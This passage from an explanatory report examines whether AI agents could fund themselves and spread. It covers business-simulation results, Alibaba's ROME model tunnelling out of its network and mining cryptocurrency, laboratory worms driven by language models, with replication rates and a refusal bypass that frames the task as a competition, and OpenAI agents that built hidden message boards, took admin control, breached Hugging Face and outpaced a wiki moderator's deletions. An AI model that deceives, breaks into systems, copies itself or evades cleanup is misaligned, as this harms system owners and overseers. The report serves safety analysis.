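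Somewhat more useful figures are available for agents that sell physical goods. Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI can run businesses, had agents operating seven vending machines in 2025. Its *Safety Report August 2025* gives their total sales, not profit, as over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine. In another trial, described by Futurism, one agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices with a starting balance of $1,000, and a second agent acted as its chief executive. The agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. More recently, an agent called Mona took 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales at a physical shop, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence. It lost money on one event in return for publicity.

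None of these accounts gives both an agent's income and its full costs, so none shows that an agent has supported itself. People also provided the starting money and the premises, and stocked the shelves. Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

### A simulated year in business

Simulations can show whether an agent stays coherent for long enough to run a business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine. The individual tasks, such as ordering stock and setting prices, were simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long periods.

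Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' successor to Vending-Bench, simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 first with $7,204 and GPT-5.4 second with $6,144. The best models in that summary kept using their tools properly all year. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached a record average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because TechRepublic describes the run as competitive, and rival sellers may have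 reduced Opus 5's profits.

Agents now lose track of what they are doing much less than early ones did, at least in a simulation. They finish the year with money in the bank but run the business much worse than a competent person would.

Model costs could still wipe out the agents' profits. According to the unofficial summary, a run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, and the agent's instructions give a price of $100 per million. At that price, the year's output would cost $6,000 to $10,000, about as much as the best agents had left at the end. At $3 per million, the price of Amazon's Ergo model, it would cost $180 to $300, plus whatever the company charged for text the model had to reread. A cheaper model might not run the business as well.

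The agents' conduct has been less encouraging than their financial results. Opus 5 made up supplier bids while setting its record. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that three earlier Claude models had been deceptive and had sought power in order to win. Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less, and it still joined price-fixing cartels. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. Fable 5 also did relatively poorly, according to Distill Intelligence, so misconduct didn't guarantee success.

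Qu and colleagues expect an agent trying to maximise revenue to drift towards spam, fraud and other illegal work if that pays better. They think safety training would reduce this drift but not reliably prevent it. An agent that cheated its customers might earn more, but it would also give them a reason to report it to its hosting company, whereas nobody had much reason to complain about Conficker.

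A simulated shop tests only part of what a self-funding agent needs to do. The agent starts with money and a working business, and it never has to find a new host or pass an identity check. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations of supermarkets, online shops and groups of shops that share a warehouse, but their main measure is still how much money the agent makes.

### The model that mined cryptocurrency

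An agent could also get money by using someone else's computers. In December 2025 a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba described something like this in *Let It Flow*, a technical report on how it trained an agent model called ROME.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. The team first suspected a configuration error or a break-in. But the alerts recurred across several training runs, and their times matched episodes in the team's logs when the agent was using tools and running code.

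In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Firewalls usually block incoming connections, but a reverse tunnel starts from the inside, and the outside computer can then send commands back through it. The team also found the agent mining cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training. It says the prompts did not ask for either action and the tasks did not require them.

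The team was using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The report's only comment on motive is that the behaviour arose as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use" during that training. "Instrumental" could mean that the model was trying to get money or outside access as a means to some end, but it could equally mean that the behaviour was a by-product of trying out many commands. The report doesn't quote the model's reasoning, name a wallet or give the amount mined. It is also unclear which model was responsible, because the passage is in a part of the report about preparing training data, and the team used several language models to produce example runs for that data.

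The story reached a wide audience only in March 2026, through articles such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). A follow-up post on X, which readers attributed to Alibaba, then gave a less alarming explanation. According to the post, the model was investigating unusually high processor use on a server, as its task required, and simulated a mining program to create a suspicious process. This reportedly happened in an isolated test environment and affected nothing outside it. That account is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which describes mining that diverted computing from training and raised costs. The post also doesn't explain the tunnel.

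If the technical report is accurate, a model under training used computing for a purpose that nobody had set, which is evidence of propensity as well as capability. It is not evidence of self-funding, which would require the agent to control the wallet that received the coins and to come back and spend them. Each training episode ends after a limited number of steps, and neither account mentions an agent keeping or spending any money.

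### Parasites and patrons

Someone can expect self-funding agents to appear soon without expecting them to be common. Qu and colleagues use this point to answer most objections. They argue that high costs may delay such agents and strict hosting companies may make them rarer, but neither rules them out. Dean Ball expects some people to release such agents deliberately, and he and Qu's group are probably right that somebody will try.

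Self-funding agents are much easier to clean up while they are rare. A few dozen that depend on a handful of hosting companies are a manageable problem, unlike a worm on computers in 170 countries. There are also reasons beyond the monthly budget to expect most of these agents to fail. An agent works from its own earlier output, so a small mistake in its records can affect every later decision. It can also break working parts of its code when it changes them. And it has to avoid a fatal mistake every month, while the people trying to remove it can fail many times and try again.

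An agent can cut the cost of replicating by copying only the text files that define it, such as its instructions and memories, and not the language model. In AI safety discussions, an agent that does this is called a "personality self-replicator." An OpenClaw agent like those in the Shapira trial would suit this well, because its files are small and the software that runs them is free. The copy is cheap to make and uses whatever model it can access, but it can't run without a model that someone else supplies.

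People compare such agents to parasites because both can do without parts that a host supplies. An agent's budget leaves out the possibility that the agent, like a parasite, doesn't earn its living. It might run on a company account that nobody checks, or on computers it has broken into, like the worms that researchers have built around language models. If many slightly different copies existed and some lasted longer than others, the ones that remained would tend to be good at lasting, whether or not anyone had designed them for it. A parasite that quickly kills its host may die before it can spread, and an agent that runs up a $6,531 bill in a day gets shut down, so the survivors would probably be cheap to run and easy to overlook.

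That prediction depends on a large population of agents that copy themselves with variations, and no such population is known to exist outside deliberate experiments like Spore.fun. Without one, the comparison explains how parasitic agents might improve but gives little reason to expect one to appear in the first place. Unlike a biological parasite, a Level 4 agent could also choose to change, rewriting its instructions after a single failure.

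The comparison also leaves out willing hosts. People pay for software they enjoy, and some of Truth Terminal's followers put money into the token it promoted. A single admirer could pay for an agent that runs for an hour a day and costs $60 a month. If that person lost interest but forgot to cancel the payment, the agent would be in the same position as the nightly script, except that it could write to them before the card expired.

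## Laboratory worms driven by language models

An agent that cannot earn enough to pay for its computing could still run, as worms do, on machines that other people pay for. In 2026 two research groups built worms around language models and measured how well the worms spread. Their results are easiest to judge by comparison with WannaCry, a worm with fixed logic that spread much faster than either of them and that one person stopped in an evening.

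### WannaCry: one flaw, one patch, one domain name

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands money to unlock them, but it also copied itself from machine to machine as Conficker did. It struck on 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined the damage to England's National Health Service (NHS).

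WannaCry got in through one flaw in the way Windows computers share files over a network. Microsoft had already released a patch, and in March and April NHS Digital, which looked after the health service's computing, had sent critical alerts telling organisations to install it. The worm could not infect a patched computer over the network because it had no other way in, but a great many computers had not been patched.

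A security researcher ended the outbreak on the evening of the attack by registering a domain name. Before locking a computer, each copy of the worm tried to contact that web address, which nobody had registered until then, and stopped if the address answered. Every copy contained the same check, so one registration stopped them all from locking more computers, although it removed none of them. The National Audit Office reported that between 15 May and mid-September NHS bodies found another 92 organisations contacting the domain, so the worm was probably still on some of their machines.

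Defenders normally block the addresses that malicious programs contact, as the Conficker Working Group did. WannaCry's kill switch required the opposite, because a reply from its domain stopped the worm, and a hospital firewall that blocked the domain would have let the worm carry on. According to BTW Media's *NHS England and WannaCry*, NHS Digital therefore advised organisations to keep the domain reachable. It also warned that later malicious programs would probably use the same flaw, which the kill switch did not fix.

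### A worm that chooses its own way in

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, replaced a worm's fixed method of attack with a language model. They used an open-weight model from 2025 without retraining it. The model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. GPUs are chips that can do the arithmetic language models need.

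The test network imitated a company network, with 33 virtual machines standing in for servers, office computers and connected devices such as cameras. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each. Some were software flaws with published descriptions, including the one WannaCry used. Others were careless mistakes, such as leaving default passwords in place, which a patch can't fix because the software is working as designed.

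The worm started on one machine and attacked each target in three steps. It looked for a weakness, tried to gain administrator control, then copied itself over and started the copy, which looked for its own targets. The model made the choices. Software around it kept notes, looked up published descriptions of flaws and simplified confusing error messages, because a model this small loses track of details over a long job. When an attempt failed, the model received the result and could try something else.

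Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human involvement. On average the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains ran to seven generations of copies. (The paper gives 23.1 as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is the share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.)

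Only 44% of single attempts gained control of a machine. About two-thirds of the failures came from badly written attack code, even though the model had chosen a sensible approach. The worm made up for this by trying again, since a machine that one copy failed to break into stayed on the list for the others. A worm with a fixed attack can also try again, but each copy of this one worked out its attack afresh and might avoid the last copy's mistake.

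Copying went better, succeeding on 88% of the machines the worm controlled, but the model had help. It kept making errors when installing its own software, so the researchers wrote tools to do most of the installation and left the model to handle the exceptions. Part of this adaptive worm therefore had fixed logic.

Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), using public documents that the researchers had put in its library. For two of the flaws, the document included instructions for the attack. Still, WannaCry could not have used a flaw published after its release. Human attackers are quick too, and somebody was exploiting one of the three flaws within ten hours of its publication.

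### What the 33 machines left out

Every machine on the test network had a weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or any monitoring. Guan and colleagues acknowledge all this and call the open layout a worst case. On a real network, most machines might have no weakness that a model of this size could use, so the 70% doesn't predict how far such a worm would spread in a company.

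The worm was also easier to catch than a criminal's version would be, because the researchers left out anything that would help it hide, partly to make their work less useful to criminals. It left consistent traces that monitoring software could detect. The researchers think an attacker could use the same model to work on concealment. The experiment offers no evidence about the fourth capacity, acting against removal.

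In the 15 main runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network, because the researchers didn't have enough chips to put one in each machine that was supposed to have one. Copies sent their questions back along the chain of earlier copies to the machine where the worm had started, which passed them to the pool. Switching off that machine would apparently have left every copy without a model. The description of the worm as "a persistent, self-sufficient virus" by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, therefore also needs a qualification (Clark, in *Import AI 467*).

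Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately. They gave the worm administrator access to machines with real GPUs and told it to set up its own model there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Ordinary copying, without a local model, worked in 30 of the same 32. Each part of a self-supporting worm has therefore worked, but the parts did not run together across the network for a week.

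### Three copies in under three hours

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested more models on a simpler problem. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) placed an agent on one machine and a deliberately insecure web application on another. They gave the agent written instructions to break in, find the login details stored there, and install a complete copy of a model and its software. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a question.

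Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' servers, so they couldn't copy themselves and instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The Qwen models copied their own files. The headline success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, so the last column below gives rates that include them.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copy, refusals left out | Working copy, all runs |
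|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 19% | 33% | 27% |

Breaking in was often easier than getting a copy to run. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs that it didn't refuse and copied the model's files across in 32, but only six of the copies ever responded. Opus 4.6, released three months later, got 29 of 36 working. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model in the table, did as well as GPT-5.4, and it needs only one GPU.

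Air and colleagues then rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. It broke into the second machine, installed itself there and passed on the instruction. The copy did the same to the third machine, through a different weakness, and the next copy did it to the fourth. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes with nobody intervening, and the researchers ended it there.

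This demonstration was a single chain, which is weak evidence of how often such chains work. If each copy had one attempt and succeeded a third of the time, as in the main tests, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. In the tests where the larger Qwen model had to start the next copy itself, it produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

A worm keeps spreading only if each copy makes more than one working copy on average, so the number of targets a copy attacks, multiplied by its success rate, has to exceed one. Counting refusals as failures, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% of runs, so each copy would need about four suitable targets. That is not many, but the researchers had told the agent where its target was. They think finding vulnerable servers that also have a GPU is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this.

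Each target also had one simple weakness and no monitoring, and stored its own login details where an intruder could read them, which real web applications rarely do. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test machines to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He still thought this was probably the first time a model had broken into a server and copied itself there. Michał Woźniak, another security specialist, saw no reason for well-protected company networks or banks to panic, according to the Hungarian site Qubit's *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le és többszörözi* (2026).

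### A worm that can refuse

Every copy of WannaCry ran the code its authors had written, but a copy driven by a language model can refuse to attack the next machine, and the worm then stops spreading from that copy. The Qwen models that refused in these tests often objected that the task was "unauthorized access".

The refusals were erratic. In separate tests of the later stages of the chain on new targets, Qwen3.5-122B refused none of its 114 runs at the second stage but 327 of 421 (78%) at the third. Air and colleagues tried 22 versions of the instructions and found they could get round refusals by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

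At the third stage, six of the 421 runs (1.4%) produced a working copy. At that rate, each copy would have to attack about 70 suitable machines to replace itself. Without the refusals, it would have to attack about 16. Refusals would therefore slow a worm considerably, but anyone who wants to release one can avoid them by choosing a model like Qwen3.6-35B, which refused nothing in 31 runs, or by retraining an open-weight model until it stops refusing.

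Refusals matter more when nobody has set an agent up to attack anything. An abandoned office agent that finds a password to somebody else's server may well leave it alone. The Palisade experiment measured capability and can't show how likely that is, because the researchers explicitly told the agents to break in and copy themselves. The worm on the 33 machines has the same limit, because Guan and colleagues built it to spread.

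Air and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how inclined models are to replicate themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although models' measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In another group's experiment, more than half the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of servers and came under pressure to keep a service running. Extra copies would have helped with that task, which helps explain the behaviour but doesn't make it easier for an absent operator to prevent.

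In both worm experiments, the agents also did smaller things that nobody had asked for. Some of the Palisade agents, most often Opus 4.6, worked out that the Qwen model was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. The worm on the 33 machines changed its own code several times after a failure. These cases are evidence that agents change their methods when they meet an obstacle, though each agent was still pursuing the job it had been given.

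### Four megabytes against 119 gigabytes

WannaCry's program file was a little under 4 megabytes, and it ran on ordinary office computers. Qwen3.5-122B's files total about 119 gigabytes, roughly 30,000 times as much, and the model needs two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At full speed, a one-gigabit-per-second office network would take about 16 minutes to transfer the model and three hundredths of a second to transfer WannaCry.

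| Worm or test | Hardware for a copy that can think | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | None needed; any vulnerable Windows computer could run a copy | More than 200,000 computers within days |
| Worm on the 33 machines | One 80 GB GPU | Half the network in about five days |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two 80 GB GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent | 30 to 60 minutes per copy |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One 80 GB GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour | Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes |

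The 33-machine worm was slow because it needed hundreds of model calls for each target. It runs the model on its victims' hardware, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing, as Guan and colleagues emphasise. But it can run the model only where it can take over a suitable GPU.

They estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them large enough, by dividing Nvidia's data-centre revenue, about $472 billion, by the price of a chip. At their quoted prices of $25,000 to $40,000, this gives 12 to 19 million, and some of the revenue came from other equipment. More importantly, the estimate counts chips, many of which sit together in large, well-guarded data centres. Air and colleagues think that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have a suitable GPU.

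A large worm is also easier to notice. O'Reilly compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new victim to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. He is surely right about a hospital or a law firm. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy GPUs are routine wherever people work with AI models, which is where a worm would find its GPUs. They also cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, while each copy of the worm takes an hour or less.

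A worm can also spread to machines without a GPU. In the 33-machine design, copies on small devices send their queries to a copy that has a model, so 28 of the machines needed no special hardware. These small copies depend on the few machines that have a model.

### Fifteen television boxes

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a worm might not need large GPUs. They suggested that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap connected devices. Instead of a GPU, they ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each, or $825 in total. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

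That is about 34,000 tokens a day. If a target took 300 calls to the model and each answer ran to 300 tokens, one target would take more than two and a half days, not counting the time the model takes to process its input. Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to double in number over days. That would be extremely slow compared with WannaCry, but still far too fast for a cleanup like the one that took a year and a half to halve Conficker's infections.

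Their test of copying is weaker evidence. In four trials out of five, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model on all eight machines of a test network. The machines had an open connection that required no password. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and was far too large to be copied to the test machines, so it ran on a separate server. Models small enough for cheap devices still made mistakes when they tried to do every step.

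Gregory Kurtzer, founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). He is right that no model copied itself. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the open connection and the separate server, and base their warning on a rough estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even if that estimate holds, criminals don't need such a worm to capture television boxes. In 2025 the conventional botnet Kimwolf included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

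### Removing a worm that can try another way

Installing one patch closed WannaCry's only way into a computer. No single patch would block the worm on the 33 machines, because it used many different weaknesses and shared the passwords it found. It could still infect a fully patched server that had a reused password.

Patching still protects individual machines. The model found no flaws that weren't already public, so a machine with current software, sensible settings and unique passwords would have given it little to use. But defenders can no longer protect everybody with one fix, and they have less time to patch because the worm can use a flaw soon after somebody publishes it. Guan and colleagues note that taking five days to reach half a network is slow for a worm, but they expect that time to shrink as models and chips improve.

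A kill switch like WannaCry's would be unreliable in a worm that edits its own code. Guan and colleagues saw this danger in their own laboratory, so they put their main safeguards in the system that ran the virtual machines, where a worm with full control of a virtual machine couldn't reach them. The safeguards blocked the worm's outside traffic, and the researchers report that it never got out. A spending limit on the account above the agent's works on the same principle. On an ordinary company network, the closest equivalent is to divide the network into sections that can't freely reach one another and keep the controls outside the machines a worm might capture.

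No vendor can withdraw an open-weight model from a compromised machine. If a vendor closed the account of a Claude or GPT agent that had broken into the machine, the agent would stop making copies, but the Qwen models it had already installed would keep running.

The weakest point of the 33-machine worm is its need for GPUs, which only five of the machines were supposed to have. If defenders disconnected those five and the machine where the worm started, the remaining copies would have no model to query and could do only what their fixed code allowed. Defenders would have to disconnect all of them at about the same time, because the worm is designed to send its queries to another GPU when one disappears and to reinfect machines that have been cleaned. Guan and colleagues describe this as intended behavior, but nobody tried to remove the worm during the runs.

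The researchers also propose monitoring for the traces that such worms leave, strictly checking every request between machines, and using similar agents to find an organisation's weaknesses first. None of these defences was in place on the test network, so the 15 runs do not measure how much each would slow a worm. The researchers plan to release the network without the worm so that others can test defences on it.

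Some experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI acting on its own. But criminals also abandon malware, as PlugX's operators apparently did, and copies of an abandoned language-model worm could keep devising new methods as long as some of them had a GPU.

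## OpenAI's agents in 2026: what came back after cleanup

Nobody tried to remove the laboratory worms while they were spreading, so those experiments couldn't test how agents respond to cleanup. Two episodes at OpenAI come closer to such a test. In both, agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another. People then deleted the messages, or shut down the server that held them, and new messages appeared.

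### Messages on an internal server

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which it describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Many agents had no direct internet access and got software from a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, the first messages on that server came from agents stuck on tasks they could not do. On 8 May 2026 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not reach, and its attempts to get them left a stray file on the server. On 12 May another agent needed a missing database file, reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a note on the server asking for it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own.

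Staff came across this traffic at least twice without ending it. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to a test of hacking ability. The agents in the test were using the server to exchange messages, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it stopped working.

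The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they also fixed the weaknesses they had found and limited what agents could ask the server to do. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, so the response dealt with the break-in without addressing why agents were leaving messages. Tests resumed on 7 July.

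On 8 July agents found another way to leave notes on an internal server of the same kind. Rzeczpospolita's *Zostawili agentom AI swobodę działania* reports that the new message board had more than 50 agents and over a thousand messages within a few hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They developed rules for sorting messages, addressing them to particular agents and settling conflicts. About 700 took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

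OpenAI did not know about the intrusion, so it did not stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after an alert about its own network. By then, Hugging Face had replaced at least two of the stolen credentials.

The second cleanup went much further than the first. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the hacking test, closed 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It also cut the sandboxes off from the shared server and later removed the server from that part of its network. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped training or running any model derived from the main one. On 29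 July, nine days after the cleanup began, staff found one more version of the model still running with little traffic and shut that down too.

### Why cleaning the server did not clean the model

OpenAI notes that while the first board existed, it was training the agents that later started the second. If they learned during training to use such boards, no repair to the server could have removed what they had learned.

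Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that it is more likely to repeat whatever it did in successful attempts. If an agent finishes a task because it found the answer in another agent's note, the adjustment favours looking for notes, whether or not anyone wanted that. The weights don't contain a copy of the note that staff could find and delete. Every agent that runs on these weights starts with the same tendency, even on a newly installed server.

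To remove the tendency, a developer has to train the model further, go back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, or stop using the model. OpenAI locked away the model and those derived from it, which made sense because a derived model starts with the original's weights.

Conficker could return to a cleaned computer only if another copy of the worm reached it, but an agent can rebuild a message board without a copy of the old one.

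OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The company reviewed records of the models' reasoning and found that agents had sometimes set up improvised channels during training and earned rewards for using them. It thinks the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. In one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes only that this "likely" made a message board a more obvious idea to the agents. The first board appeared in May with no earlier one on that server to copy, so the July agents might also have invented theirs independently.

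In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test have never been solved by any model. These tasks are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47). The repairs of early July apparently left the impossible tasks in place, and agents that resumed on 7 July soon got stuck on them again.

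Leftover files caused a separate problem on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had trained this model differently in the later stages, where developers shape much of a model's behaviour, but the keys and code would have been useful to any capable agent that found them. These agents could create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so they did not have to leave a program installed, and someone searching the server only for installed malware could have missed the problem.

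Most of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. The nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' behaviour, according to Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but METR (2026) says their work mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training. Their report therefore can't confirm where the agents learned to use message boards.

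### A wiki with twenty edits in ten years

The second episode took place on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that any visitor can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents started posting there on 24 May 2026, according to the timeline that programmer Simon Willison compiled from the researchers' findings in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). The agents had ordinary web research tasks with a time limit, and they left answers on the wiki to help one another finish in time.

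Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, signed with 3,700 different names. Other reports of the same research give 15,000 edits or 17,000 posts, probably because the counts cover different things. The number of names is a poor estimate of the number of agents, since one agent could have used several.

A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, apparently took them for spam, and began deleting them. Two weeks later, posting surged to about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator deleted pages by hand each evening, in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent warned in a post that a deletion sweep seemed to be working through the alphabet. It named a backup page, starting with "ZZZ", that the sweep would reach last. Other agents made similar backups.

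Business Today (2026) reports that over five days the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day and the agents created about 400. That would leave some 1,500 extra pages, or about two weeks' work at the moderator's pace. The cleanup in fact went on for five weeks after the edits stopped, so the moderator either slowed down or had a larger backlog than these figures suggest. (Only three days separate the first backup pages from the end of the main activity, so the five days must have started earlier.)

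Conficker's developers took days or weeks to answer a countermeasure. On the wiki, agents answered the moderator's method on the day they described it, without a person telling them how. Their restoring of deleted files is evidence, from outside a laboratory network, of the last of the four capacities, acting against removal. However, they were protecting their messages, not themselves. According to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the agents also discussed how to avoid detection and keep their messages available after a shutdown. Researchers who test whether agents accept shutdown look for something stronger, an agent that tries to keep itself running.

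The edits continued after the moderator's deletions. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, after visits to the wiki from internet addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers who found the posts think OpenAI staff saw the posts and shut the agents down (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). A last burst of edits on another topic followed on 1 and 2 July. It may have come from a separate group of agents, or from some that the shutdown missed.

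### What OpenAI has confirmed

Four researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the wiki posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. They recognised OpenAI's agents from circumstantial evidence. About half the names referred to the company, and much of the activity came from cloud servers of a kind it sometimes uses. Ars Technica notes that the researchers could read the posts but not the reasoning behind them.

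Just before the researchers published their findings on 4 September, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not comment on a report it had not seen. It disputed that the agents had tried to hack the wiki, denied unnamed sources' claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion. The next day it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own. It calls the episode misalignment, meaning that a model did not follow human intentions, and argues that AI companies have no common standard for disclosing such cases. On 16 September *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out OpenAI's own standard, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour.

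OpenAI did not say in its first statement when it had learned of the wiki. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) that the company knew before the intrusion into Hugging Face, because visits from OpenAI's addresses came right before the posts stopped. If he is right, some people at OpenAI had seen agents rebuild a deleted message board more than two weeks before the company restarted its tests on 7 July. OpenAI has said that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand what the messages were. Both accounts can be true if knowledge of the problem had not reached the people doing the cleanup.

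It is also unclear how agents found such an obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, so that new agents already knew about the wiki. Mowshowitz offers a small clue that habits spread this way. He thinks the wiki explains where the "zz" filename prefix came from, which also appeared in the Hugging Face episode. If so, a trick for dodging one moderator's deletions turned up on a server where that moderator had no power. Agents could have picked it up through training, or they might have read about it on the server or thought of it themselves. OpenAI's statement that the two episodes were unrelated doesn't rule out training, because separate groups of agents can run on related models.

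The question may soon be easier to answer. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over unsafe testing. According to Inc. Russia, his complaint mentions at least 80 incidents, including the one on DseWiki. OpenAI denied systematically neglecting safety and said every large developer faces such risks. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI has also announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other outside groups access to experimental models, their training data and versions saved during training.

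Researchers could use those saved versions to test OpenAI's explanation directly, by giving the same impossible task and the same shared server to a version saved before May and to a later one. If only the later version looked for messages, the explanation would be much stronger. But Apollo Research can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

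### Dormant sites as free storage

A site like DseWiki is useful to agents because it is free for them and few people look at it. The agents did not need a hosting account, and the site's owner paid to keep their messages online. By comparison, Sekoia paid $7 for PlugX's abandoned address.

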